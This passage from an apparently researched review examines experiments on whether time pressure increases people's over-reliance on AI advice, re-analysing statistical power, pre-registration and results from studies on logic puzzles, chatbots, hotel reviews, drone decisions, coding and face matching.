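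The model would be better than a line through four averages, but it can't make up for the small number of cases. Estimating x requires using eight records to estimate how much the benefit of time varies across all records, and the result would be very uncertain. Many researchers leave out the term for this variation because the model fits more easily without it. Their interval is then narrower, but it applies only to the cases they used.

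### Why small studies exaggerate

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real. With a standard error of 0.0043, an estimated slope must be at least about 0.0085 to be significant. If the true slope were 0.005, which is 7.5 points over 15 seconds, a study like Experiment 1 would find a significant effect only about 20% of the time. When it did, the estimate would be at least 1.7 times the true slope, because a smaller estimate would not be significant.

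The table extends this calculation to other true effects, assuming the same standard error throughout (own calculation).

| True rise in rejections from 10 to 25 seconds | Chance of a significant result | Average estimate when significant and in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12% | 16 points |
| 7.5 points | 21% | 16 points |
| 10 points | 34% | 17 points |
| 15 points | 63% | 19 points |
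| 20 points | 87% | 22 points |

A study of this size tends to report a rise of 16 to 19 points whether the true rise is 5 or 15. The published line rises by about 14 or 15 points, which does little to distinguish the two. A planner who expects a 19-point benefit from making staff wait could easily get a third of that.

*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates how often results like this hold up when somebody repeats the study, in experimental economics, psychology and experimental social science. A repeat with the same sample size counted as successful if it found a significant effect in the same direction. For an original result with a p-value of 0.05, the chance of success was between 10% and 25%, depending on the field. For a p-value of 0.01, it was between 23% and 40%. To reach 80% in experimental economics, the original p-value had to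 be below 0.00006.

These estimates come from a statistical model of how large the true effects in each field tend to be. Vu and Faridani checked the model against 70 findings that other researchers had tried to replicate, adjusting for the sample sizes of the replications. It predicted the outcomes slightly better than betting markets among academics did. In the model, the odds are so poor because many true effects are small and many studies have low power, so a result that just reaches significance often combines a small effect with good luck.

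Experiment 1's result falls between the two p-values, so if research on AI advice resembles psychology, an identical study would have a 22% to 37% chance of succeeding. These figures are only a guide, because human-computer interaction was not among the three fields and Experiment 1 may differ from the typical psychology study. They are still well below the roughly 60% chance that would apply if the published slope were exactly right (own calculation).

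A failed repeat would not settle much either. For a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani put the chance that the true effect is close to zero at 16%. A failed repeat of the same size raises that chance only to 21%, because studies of that size often miss real effects. A successful repeat lowers it from 16% to 2%. By the same reasoning, one more study with 47 people could strengthen the case for extra time considerably but weaken it only a little.

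### What pre-registration would have fixed

Every analysis involves choices, and researchers who make them after seeing the data may favour the ones that support their hypothesis, even without meaning to mislead. *Reducing bias, increasing transparency and calibrating confidence with preregistration* describes how this freedom lets scientists fool themselves as well as others. Pre-registration removes much of this freedom by fixing the choices in advance.

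In Experiment 1, the researchers first had to choose which comparison to make. At least four tests would suit their hypothesis, and the evidence looks stronger in some than in others. The table shows approximate two-sided p-values, calculated for this report as if all answers were independent.

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Straight-line trend across all four times (the published test) | 0.02 to 0.03 |
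| 25 seconds against 10 seconds only | 0.008 |
| Any difference among the four times | 0.07 at most |
| Trend on probe trials against trend on the other 28 cases | 0.04 |

The third figure is an upper limit because it depends on the averages at 15 and 20 seconds, which the researchers chart but do not give as numbers. The fourth assumes that disagreement on the other cases stayed exactly flat. The fourth figure matters because Rastogi and colleagues argue that time helps specifically where people have reason to disagree. To show that, they need evidence that the two trends differ from each other, not just that one is significant while the other looks flat.

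There were further choices behind these:

- The outcome could be disagreement, accuracy, or the confidence that participants rated as low, medium or high after each answer.
- The analysis could cover the probe trials alone or all the cases where the AI was wrong, including its seven natural errors.
- Time could mean the length of the enforced period or the time a person actually took to answer, which the experimenters also recorded.
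- The researchers could keep every participant or exclude those who answered too quickly, ignored the record or always agreed with the AI.

With five unrelated tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23% (own calculation). The tests listed here overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. A reader who sees one significant test cannot tell whether the researchers tried others.

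The table also supplies an argument in the researchers' favour. Comparing the longest and shortest periods is the simplest test, and it would have given a much lower p-value than the one implied by their interval, so anyone hunting for significance would probably have used it. A trend across all four times is a more natural way to test a hypothesis about increasing time, and it uses all the probe data.

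Other features of the study make deliberate or accidental cherry-picking less likely. The paper states a single, directional hypothesis for Experiment 1. The restriction to probe trials follows from that hypothesis, and the experimenters had to build those trials before anyone took part. Because the times were shuffled, fatigue or growing distrust is unlikely to explain the result. It is also plausible that people who barely have time to read a record catch fewer errors, which makes this modest result more believable than an equally modest one that nobody would have expected.

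A pre-registered study with the same 47 people and eight cases would have given an equally uncertain estimate, but readers could have taken its p-value at face value. Pre-registration might also have prompted the researchers to justify their sample size and notice how little statistical power the study had.

### One-sided tests in Experiment 2

The p-values in Experiment 2 need another adjustment. A two-sided test counts a difference between two groups in either direction, while a one-sided test counts only a difference in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value when the result goes that way. Recalculating the p-values shows that Rastogi and colleagues used one-sided tests. For example, one test has a statistic of 1.52 with 183 degrees of freedom and a published p-value of 0.06, but the two-sided p-value is 0.13 (own calculation).

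The p-value of another test also shows that it was one-sided. The earlier version of the paper compares the overall accuracy of the confidence-time group with that of people working alone. The test statistic is −0.21, meaning that the group with AI advice did very slightly worse, and the p-value is 0.58. A two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.83 (own calculation).

One-sided tests are legitimate when researchers commit to a direction beforehand, and the paper does state directional hypotheses. Without a dated record, however, readers have to trust that the researchers chose the direction before seeing the data. A one-sided test also cannot detect an effect in the opposite direction, so it would have returned a large p-value for the unexpectedly low agreement on high-confidence cases.

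The main positive finding remains significant after the adjustment. The label group's advantage on low-confidence errors had a p-value of 0.003, or 0.006 if that test was also one-sided, and would remain significant even after a strict correction for eight comparisons (own calculation). This makes it much stronger evidence than the slope in Experiment 1, although it reflects the label and the extra time together.

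The degrees of freedom also leave it unclear who was included in the analysis. The earlier version lists 176 participants, in groups of 41, 44, 44 and 47. The degrees of freedom in its tests are consistent only with groups of 46, 45, 47 and 48, or 186 people in all (own calculation). The researchers may have left ten people out of the count but not out of the tests, or made a reporting error. In the final version, 183 degrees of freedom would normally mean a comparison of two groups totalling 185 people, but no two of the five published group sizes add up to that. These discrepancies are too small to overturn any conclusion, but a pre-registered rule for exclusions and a public data file would have cleared them up.

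A pre-registration would also have fixed the number of participants. If the 479 people in the final version include those in the earlier one, the researchers tested their hypotheses once, found no significant support for their time allocation rule, and then collected more data. Testing twice at the 5% level in this way raises the chance of a false positive to between 8% and 9% (own calculation). Researchers can correct for a second test if they plan for it.

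### Pre-registration and data sharing in the field

The 2022 study was typical of its field in these respects. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (2025), Collins describes reading hundreds of experimental papers on how people work with AI and finding almost no pre-registration. Fewer than 10% had data in an open repository. When he emailed researchers to ask for data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, and most of the rest never replied. He took no formal sample, so his percentages are rough.

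*Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) cites a more systematic count, a review that found only 32 papers with a pre-registration from 2018 to 2021 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. CHI published 600 papers in 2017 and 637 in 2022, so the share with a pre-registration was probably between 1% and 2% (own calculation). The share among experiments must have been higher, because many CHI papers report interviews or new designs and have no hypothesis to register.

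They also cite a survey of CHI authors from 2018 and 2019, where around 40% said they had shared some data and 21% said they had shared raw data. That is well above Collins's estimate, but authors who share data may have been more willing to answer the survey, and Collins counted only data in open repositories.

Collins saw no trend towards improvement, but Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues did. They compared 118 papers from CHI 2017 with 127 from CHI 2022 on 45 criteria, including ethics approval and access to materials. The later papers did better on 18 criteria, ten of which concerned transparency.

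Conference rules have done little to push researchers to share data or pre-register their studies. Collins quotes a policy of the Association for Computing Machinery, which published the 2022 study, that "strongly recommends" sharing research materials but does not require it. The organisers of CHI 2026 listed grossly insufficient research transparency among their grounds for rejecting a paper at the first stage, but that rule does not require data or a pre-registration.

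Some researchers also misunderstand what pre-registration involves. Researchers can change their method after pre-registering as long as they disclose the change, but one participant in *Embracing Transparency* (2024), a study of early-career researchers in human-computer interaction, believed they could not. Another had never pre-registered anything because the main conferences in their area were CHI and similar venues.

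Sharing data doesn't guarantee that the results can be reproduced. *On the Computational Reproducibility of Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) reports an attempt to rerun the analysis for every CHI paper that had shared both study data and code. The researchers could fully reproduce 49% of the papers. The rate could well be lower among papers with no public data, because the papers tested came from authors who had chosen to open their work to inspection.

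Pre-registration has limits. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not pre-registered. The pre-registered studies typically had larger samples and more often included a power calculation. But they reported positive results just as often, their effects were no smaller, and they contained as many statistical errors. Researchers choose whether to pre-register, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

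One reason for the disappointing comparison may be that many plans are too vague to rule anything out. Poole et al. (2024) found in *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* that the plans they examined were especially vague about design and analysis. Only 28% of the papers they sampled either kept to their analysis plan or disclosed every departure from it. If the plan for Experiment 1 had been only to test "the effect of time on anchoring", it would have allowed all four tests in the table above. To be useful, it would have had to specify the straight-line trend, the eight probe trials, the exclusion rule and what the bootstrap would resample.

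## Experiments with deadlines on reasoning and text tasks

Later experiments on reasoning and text tasks have mostly hurried people instead of making them wait, so they can show whether time pressure increases over-reliance, but not whether extra time reduces it. In the clearest case, on-screen timers raised over-reliance from 41% to 59% on a set of logic puzzles. A larger, pre-registered experiment with a chatbot found no increase in over-reliance, although its time limit lowered accuracy whether the chatbot was right, wrong or absent.

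### Logic puzzles with timers on the screen

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023; final version 2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked paid online participants to prescribe medicines for a series of sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking combinations of symptoms to medicines. All the necessary information was on the screen, so the task required logic but no medical knowledge. The best medicine scored 1, and a wrong one scored 0. Some aliens also had a second-best medicine, which treated fewer symptoms and scored 0.5.

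The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It gave a short reason with each recommendation. Swaroop and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when a person followed either a wrong or a second-best recommendation. This definition is broader than following wrong advice, since the second-best medicines also worked.

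One group had no AI, one saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle (advice-first), one saw it only after giving their own answer (answer-first), and one had a random mix of these three arrangements. In the timed version, one clock counted down the whole session and another counted down the recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned red at zero and ran into negative numbers, but people could still answer, so it put pressure on them without setting a strict deadline.

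In Experiment 1, 159 people each completed four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance in the advice-first group was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). However, the researchers noticed that people who started without timers worked faster in their second untimed block than in their first, keeping up their speed from the timed block in between.

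For Experiment 2, the researchers therefore gave 316 new participants a single 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or with none.

| Group | Average score, no timers | Average score, timers | Seconds per alien, no timers | Seconds per alien, timers | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice-first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
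| Answer-first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

The 18-point rise in the advice-first group was significant (p = 0.008), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 29 points (own calculation). This is the best evidence from a reasoning task that hurrying people makes them over-rely on AI recommendations.

The average score barely changed, partly because only 40% of the recommendations were inferior. An 18-percentage-point rise in following them affects about 7% of all puzzles, and people still earn half a mark on half of those. Even if people would otherwise have chosen the best medicine on all of these puzzles, the average score would have dropped by only about 0.05 (own calculation). Hurried people may also have accepted more of the good recommendations, but the researchers measured only score, time and over-reliance, not under-reliance.

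Without the AI, timers cut the average score from 0.66 to 0.51. Only about 20 people worked alone in each version, so the true drop could be from 0.02 to 0.28 (own calculation). Still, the drop fits the idea that hurried people work through the rules less thoroughly, which would explain the extra over-reliance without any anchoring. People working alone also scored below the AI's 0.70 in both versions, so following it was often sensible, and more so with a timer.

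At 41 seconds per alien, a person treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, compared with 16 at 76 seconds (own calculation). The hurried advice-first group therefore treated nearly twice as many at almost the same quality. Slowing these people down would have reduced over-reliance, but it would not have been worthwhile unless each bad prescription did serious harm.

#### Answer-first and the other groups

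With timers, over-reliance was 44% for answer-first advice, 15 points lower than for advice-first (p = 0.04). Answer-first also took 14 seconds longer per alien, so the benefit could come from the order, the extra time or both. In an exploratory analysis of the mixture group under time pressure, the half of participants who over-relied most scored about 55% on hard puzzles with advice-first and 70% with answer-first. The other half did about equally well either way and were faster with advice-first. Each half contained only about 23 people (own calculation), and the researchers sorted them by their behaviour in the same session, so the 15-point gain on hard puzzles needs to be tested again.

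Swaroop and colleagues conclude that the effect of time pressure depends on how the AI presents its advice, because over-reliance differed between the groups when there was a timer but not when there wasn't. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Timers raised over-reliance by 18 points with advice-first and 8 with answer-first, but the 95% interval for the difference between those increases runs from about −7 to 27 points (own calculation), so the difference may be chance. In the mixture group, over-reliance was six points lower with timers, which may also be chance.

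People who spent longer on each puzzle over-relied less on the AI, both with and without timers. Slower people may be more careful, so this doesn't show that time caused the difference. The published statistics are also inconsistent. The researchers report a correlation of −0.04 with a p-value of 0.0008, but with their sample size a correlation that small would have a p-value of about 0.64 (own calculation).

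### Carry-over between time conditions

Experiment 1 illustrates a risk of testing the same person under several time conditions. Working under one condition can change how the person behaves in the next, and shuffling the order does not prevent this carry-over.

Half the participants in Experiment 1 began with a timed block, so both of their untimed blocks came after a timed one. The other half had one untimed block before they saw a timer and one after, so only a quarter of all untimed blocks came before any timer. If hurried habits persisted completely, the differences in Experiment 1 should have been roughly a quarter of those in Experiment 2. For advice-first, that means 4.5 points of over-reliance and 9 seconds per alien. The actual differences were 5 points and 9 seconds (own calculation). The closeness of the match is partly luck, because the over-reliance figures in Experiment 1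 each have a standard error of 5 points, but it fits the researchers' explanation well.

Rastogi and colleagues also gave each person several time conditions in their first experiment, and about half of the participants would have had 10 seconds per case before they had 25. If those people kept deciding quickly, the reported rise in rejections understates the effect of 25 seconds on someone who has not been rushed. If others stayed careful when they moved from a long block to a short one, that would also shrink the difference. Carry-over may have been weaker in that study, though, because participants could not finish a case early and so gained nothing by hurrying.

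Contrast between blocks could instead exaggerate the effect of time. Ten seconds may feel short to someone who has just had 25, and that person may panic more than someone who has only had 10. Comparing only each participant's first block would avoid both problems, but it would leave about 12 people and 24 answers on probe trials at each length of time (own calculation), far too few for a useful estimate.

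Carry-over might also help explain why the confidence-time group in the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues gained so little from its 25-second periods, which alternated with 10-second ones. If people got used to deciding fast in the short periods, they may not have used the extra time in the long ones. An organisation that always allows 25 seconds could then see a benefit that one alternating between 10 and 25 does not.

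Using a separate group for each time condition removes carry-over, but stable differences between people no longer cancel out. The experiment therefore needs more participants to be equally precise.

### A chatbot and a 30-second limit

In the alien task, the recommendation appeared whether or not people wanted it. Chatbot users choose whether to ask, so a deadline can also change how often they see advice. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this situation in three pre-registered experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, where they use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw considers showing people a ready-made AI answer a poor substitute for letting them decide whether to consult a live assistant, Dolan (2026) reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*.

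Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, a version of ChatGPT, randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

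Of the 485 participants in the second experiment, 228 had 30 seconds for each question and 257 had no limit. Everyone answered seven questions, six with the option of using the chatbot and one alone as a no-advice baseline. People consulted the chatbot almost as often with the time limit (50% of questions) as without it (54%).

| | No limit | 30 seconds | Change in points (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
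| Followed the chatbot after consulting it, when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% | −12.9 |
| Followed the chatbot after consulting it, when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% | −2.3 |
| Accuracy of people who used it at least twice, when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% | −8.7 |
| Accuracy of people who used it at least twice, when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% | −8.3 |
| Accuracy of people who used it once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% | −17.5 |
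| Accuracy on the question without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% | −14.3 |

Over-reliance was very high among people who consulted the chatbot, with or without the 30-second limit, and the limit did not raise it. Under-reliance changed more, because people with the limit followed less of the right advice. They followed right advice slightly less often than wrong advice, while people without a limit followed it slightly more often. This apparent loss of the ability to tell right advice from wrong may be due to chance, because the test of whether the limit affected the two rates differently gave a p-value of 0.102.

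Timeouts make these rates hard to interpret. Asking the chatbot a question and reading its reply uses up part of the 30 seconds, and Shaw and Nave scored unanswered questions as wrong. If an unanswered question also counted as not following the chatbot, timeouts would lower both rates. If timeouts caused the whole drop in following right advice, about 16% of the questions on which people consulted the chatbot would have timed out. If the same share timed out when the chatbot was wrong, people followed about 86% of the wrong advice on the questions they did answer, compared with 75% without a time limit (own calculation). Timeouts could therefore be masking a rise in over-reliance about as large as some of those found in other experiments. To settle this, researchers would need to count timeouts separately from answers that differ from the AI's.

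The comparison also depends on who chose to ask the chatbot. Although Shaw and Nave assigned the time limit at random, people who open a chatbot when they have 30 seconds may differ from those who open it with more time. The question without a chatbot avoids this problem. Accuracy on it fell from 46.9% to 32.6% under the time limit (p = 0.0015), which confirms that the deadline made people worse at the task itself.

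This also gave people in a hurry a stronger reason to consult the chatbot. Compared with the question that everyone answered alone, frequent users under the deadline did about 39 points better when the chatbot was right and 20 points worse when it was wrong. Without a deadline, they did 33 points better and 27 points worse. By these figures, consulting the chatbot improves accuracy if it is right more than 35% of the time under the deadline, or more than 44% of the time without one (own calculation). The estimate is rough because frequent users were not a random group. Still, it shows why following wrong advice more often under pressure would not necessarily be a mistake, because people's own answers also get worse.

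Money and feedback changed people's behaviour more than time did. In the third experiment, which had 450 participants and no time limit, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents per correct answer, plus entry into a $20 lottery, and told them after each question whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, this group rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%. Unlike general wariness, the combination of payment and feedback reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. But many decisions at work can't be checked against a correct answer immediately, and the experiment doesn't show how much the payments alone would have achieved.

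### Hotel reviews and a bonus for speed

When a deadline comes with a financial penalty, it is hard to tell which of the two affects people. Haduong and Smith (2024; revised 2025), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers chose 24 reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half.

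Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes, in random order:

- In the basic scheme, they earned 50 cents for every correct answer.
- In the loss scheme, they earned the same but also lost 80 cents for every wrong answer.
- In the timed scheme, they earned 50 cents only if they gave the correct answer within 30 seconds.

The experiment separately divided participants by what they saw with the AI's verdict. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI, and a third saw a short justification written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT justified whatever verdict the AI had given, even when it was wrong.

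Haduong and Smith used two measures. The first is how often people who start with the wrong answer switch after receiving correct advice, and a fall in it means more under-reliance. The second is how often people who start with the right answer keep it after receiving wrong advice, and a fall in it means more over-reliance.

In the group with written justifications, both measures were significantly lower in the timed scheme than in the basic one (corrected p = 0.028 for switching and 0.009 for standing firm). The timed scheme had no significant effect in the other groups. These results fit better with people becoming worse at telling good advice from bad than with Haduong and Smith's conclusion that time pressure made people rely more on the AI. People who simply deferred to the AI more would have switched to right advice more often. One participant did write, however, that they just went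 along with the AI's verdict when timed.

Even that conclusion rests on few answers per person. In each scheme, each participant saw right advice on four reviews and wrong advice on four. Their first answers were right about half the time, so each person's score on either measure typically depended on only two reviews (own calculation). The accuracy figures are little help. Accuracy after advice was 55% in the basic scheme and 52% in the timed one, but the published table repeats the same numbers for all three explanation groups. According to the text, written justifications raised accuracy significantly, so at least some of the table must be wrong.

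Another problem is that the deadline affected the bonus. A correct answer after 40 seconds earned 50 cents in the basic scheme but nothing in the timed scheme, so people might have hurried, stopped caring once they were late, or become anxious about losing money. A fourth scheme with a visible 30-second timer and no effect on pay would have helped separate these reactions. The regression doesn't separate them, because it uses a single "pressure" variable for both the loss scheme and the timed scheme.

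The time limit was also looser than participants' speed suggests. They took about 30 seconds per review in the other schemes, so an average person could have met the limit without speeding up. In the timed scheme they took about 20 seconds, two-thirds of the time available. Advice-first participants in the alien task likewise used 41 of their recommended 60 seconds. A visible clock seems to make people finish early, so researchers need to measure how long people took to know how much time a deadline removed.

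The loss scheme came closer to the remedy of taking more time, because participants facing an 80-cent penalty spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. Their accuracy hardly changed. In the group with written justifications, people resisted wrong advice significantly less often than under the basic scheme (corrected p = 0.016). The threat of losing money may have caused this by itself, so the result doesn't prove that extra time does harm, but it does show that people can spend longer on a decision and still over-rely more. There is also little reason to expect more reading to help when the text contains few clues that people can recognise.

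### Drone decisions and coding tasks

Two other studies of time pressure did not measure how often people followed wrong advice, so they don't show that it increases over-reliance. In the first, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 military cadets and officers in Brussels played drone operators and decided whether to attack. They had either 4 or 15 seconds for each decision, with or without an AI recommendation. In some scenarios an attack was clearly justified or clearly wrong, while in others it offered a military advantage but carried a high risk to civilians or infrastructure.

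Salatino and colleagues expected the shorter limit to make people rely more on the AI, but they analysed how often people attacked, not how often they agreed with the recommendation. The only significant effect they report for these decisions was that of scenario type. Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified cases, 60% of the morally difficult ones and 2% of the clearly wrong ones. The difficult cases have no agreed right answer, so even counting agreement would not have shown over-reliance in them.

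People did feel slightly less responsible when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 70.8 with 4 seconds and 73.3 with 15. The researchers take this as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance, but a person can feel less responsible for a decision without having copied it from an AI. The degrees of freedom also imply that the samples were smaller than they first appear, with only 28 people in the analysis of attacks and 34 in the analysis of responsibility (own calculation).

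Salatino and colleagues cite a more relevant experiment, published by Tatasciore and Loft in 2024, in which people used automated advice to assign unmanned vehicles to missions. They caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds per decision than when they had 25. Those limits are close to the shortest and longest periods in the student task, and the effect is in the same direction as the one Rastogi and colleagues reported.

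The second study concerns much longer tasks. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, had 40 freelance developers build web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had a limit of one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded each person's screen activity and converted it into a list of steps. An AI model then estimated which steps the person would have needed to do the same work without AI tools. If n is the number of recorded steps and m is the estimated number without AI, then:

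offloading score = (m − n) / m

Someone who took 150 steps and would have needed 250 without AI scores 0.4, because the tools saved 40% of the steps. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four hours (p = 0.018).

Padmakumar and colleagues made this comparison to test whether their score measures reliance. They already believed, based on earlier research, that time pressure increases reliance, so they reasoned that a valid score should be higher in the one-hour group. Equal scores would have given them reason to doubt the score, not the effect of time. Citing the result as proof of that effect is therefore circular. The research they cite for their assumption includes the alien puzzles and the hotel reviews, so the study adds no independent support for those results either.

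The data are less persuasive without that assumption. The researchers compared four other measures and found no significant difference in any of them. The closest to significance was the share of code from AI tools, which was 15% with one hour and 5% with four (p = 0.072). Both groups averaged nearly the same number of AI-assisted steps (17 and 18), but the four-hour group took more steps without AI (157 compared with 132). Part of the difference in scores therefore comes from people with more time doing more work themselves.

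In this study, the one-hour group reused the AI's output directly in 26% of their interactions with it, compared with 12% in the four-hour group, and rejected it less often (16% compared with 23%). But the researchers did not record whether the output was correct, and reusing correct code is not over-reliance. They also found a cluster of developers who had moderate to high offloading scores but still understood their finished code well. Some of these developers had used the AI for features they did not know how to build.

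## Experiments with deadlines on image tasks: face matching, pathology and baggage screening

When the evidence is a picture, a time limit restricts how much people can see as well as how long they can think. In two experiments, one on face matching and one on tumour samples, people with less time moved further towards the AI's advice. They did not accept wrong advice significantly more often in either experiment, but both included too little wrong advice to rule out an increase. Older experiments in which people searched images had mixed results on whether a deadline increases reliance.

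### Matching faces after 2, 5 or 10 seconds

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. They pre-registered the experiment and published the data, while Rastogi and colleagues did neither for the student task.

Participants judged 78 pairs of faces, half of them matches. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and then disappeared. Participants answered "same" or "different" and marked the answer as a guess, probable or definite. They then saw a facial recognition system's answer next to their own and gave a final answer. Everyone judged 26 pairs at each viewing time, and the researchers rotated the sets of pairs so that each set appeared at every viewing time across participants.

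The researchers told participants, truthfully, that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs, or 72 out of 78. The six errors were probe trials. The real system had classified every pair correctly, so the researchers reversed its answer on two pairs at each viewing time, choosing pairs that were hardest for it to classify.

| Viewing time | Accuracy of first answers (own calculation) | Accuracy of final answers | Answers changed after advice | Relative fall in accuracy after wrong advice |
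|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

As the researchers had predicted, advice improved accuracy more after 2 seconds of viewing than after 10 (p = 0.005). People also changed their answers more often after 2 seconds (p = 0.005).

Much of the rise in changed answers may reflect worse first answers rather than much greater trust in the system. Hurried people made more mistakes in their first answers, so they disagreed more often with a system that was nearly always right, and Hua and colleagues note that this gave them more occasions to change their minds. When a first answer differed from the system's, people switched roughly 49% to 51% of the time after 2 seconds and 44% to 47% of the time after 10 (own calculation), so hurried people were slightly readier to give way.

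At every viewing time, people with advice did far worse than the system would have done alone. Overall, they rejected about 17% of its right answers and 27% of its wrong ones. Rejecting right answers lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while rejecting wrong ones raised it by 2 (own calculation). Under-reliance reduced accuracy far more than over-reliance did in this task.

Whether people changed their answers depended mostly on how sure they already were. When the system was right, they changed 30% of the answers they had called guesses and 7% of those they had called definite. When it was wrong, the figures were 33% and 7%. They showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. When their first answer differed from the system's, they changed it about 49% of the time if the system was right and 40% if it was wrong (own calculation).

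### Why the result for wrong advice is inconclusive

Hua and colleagues had also predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors after a shorter look. Wrong advice lowered accuracy at all three viewing times, but the size of the drop did not vary significantly with viewing time (p = 0.29).

Each person received wrong advice twice at each viewing time, which gave the researchers 258 answers to wrong advice per viewing time. But wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and only about 45% of first answers on these pairs were right. That leaves about 115 useful answers per viewing time. Across the whole experiment, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one 138 times (own calculation).

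A real effect could easily go unnoticed with so few answers. If time pressure increased acceptance of wrong advice by the same small amount as it increased acceptance of advice in general, accuracy on these pairs would have fallen by only one to three percentage points more at 2 seconds than at 10. The 95% interval for such a difference extends about six points either way (own calculation).

The planned test was also a poor measure of how readily people gave up right answers. It compared falls in accuracy in percentage points, and hurried people had fewer right answers to give up. For example, if 40% of first answers were right after 2 seconds and people gave up 44% of those, accuracy would fall by 18 points. If 49% were right after 10 seconds and people gave up 31% of those, it would fall by 15 points. These figures fit the published results. The share of right answers given up differs by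 13 points, but the test would show a difference of only 3 points (own calculation).

The difference between the 44% and 31% has a rough 95% interval of 1 to 26 points (own calculation). This is tentative evidence of an effect, but Hua and colleagues did not plan this comparison, and the interval assumes that every answer is independent. It is also weak evidence about face pairs in general, because only six pairs came with wrong advice.

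Whether time pressure increased over-reliance here depends on how over-reliance is defined. If it means giving a final answer that matches wrong advice, it probably did increase, because accuracy on these pairs, averaged over first and final answers, was significantly lower after a shorter look (p < 0.001). But the first answers, which provide a no-advice baseline, show that people were already making more of the same errors before they saw the advice. The evidence that time pressure made the advice itself more harmful is much weaker.

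More participants or more AI errors would make the test stronger. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect in an analysis of all 26 pairs at each viewing time, not just the two the AI got wrong. They kept errors rare so that the system would be about as accurate as modern ones. At that rate of one error in 13 pairs, ten errors at each of the three viewing times would require 390 pairs (own calculation). A less accurate AI would make more errors in the same number of pairs, but people might then have good reason to trust it less.

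#### An earlier attempt

Hua and colleagues had already pre-registered and run an experiment with the same aim and a different set of faces. The effect was in the predicted direction but was not significant, despite a large sample. The researchers suspected the task was too easy, because people did unexpectedly well without advice and had little room to improve. They then repeated the experiment with harder faces.

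The evidence that advice helps under time pressure remains fairly convincing even when both attempts are counted, as they should be. The later experiment's p-value of 0.007 would still be significant after a correction for two attempts. But the effect may depend on the task being hard enough for people to need help.

### Time to look and time to decide

The faces disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds and did not reappear, but participants had unlimited time to consider the system's advice and answer. The experiment therefore varied how much evidence people collected without limiting their time to decide.

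Participants in the student task who doubted the AI's prediction could recheck the record for a reason to reject it, but those in the face task had only their memory of the faces, however long they thought. If people over-rely on AI because they don't recheck the evidence after seeing its advice, participants in the face task had no chance to correct this.

A shorter look at an image, like a blurrier image, gives people weaker evidence of their own. Relying more on the advice can then be sensible, as it can for the chatbot users under a deadline. So if people switch their answers more often after 2 seconds, that does not show that they thought less carefully about the advice.

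The comparison between 5 and 10 seconds comes closest to testing the remedy of giving people more time than they would choose. Hua and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people without a time limit took 5 to 6 seconds on average to match a pair of faces, so 5 seconds was about enough for an average person and 10 seconds was generous. Doubling the time reduced the share of changed answers from 17.0% to 14.8% (p = 0.04), but final accuracy rose only from 79.3% to 79.8%. The extra time mainly improved the answers people gave before they saw the advice, and the advice then removed most of the difference in accuracy.

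### How far pathologists moved towards the advice

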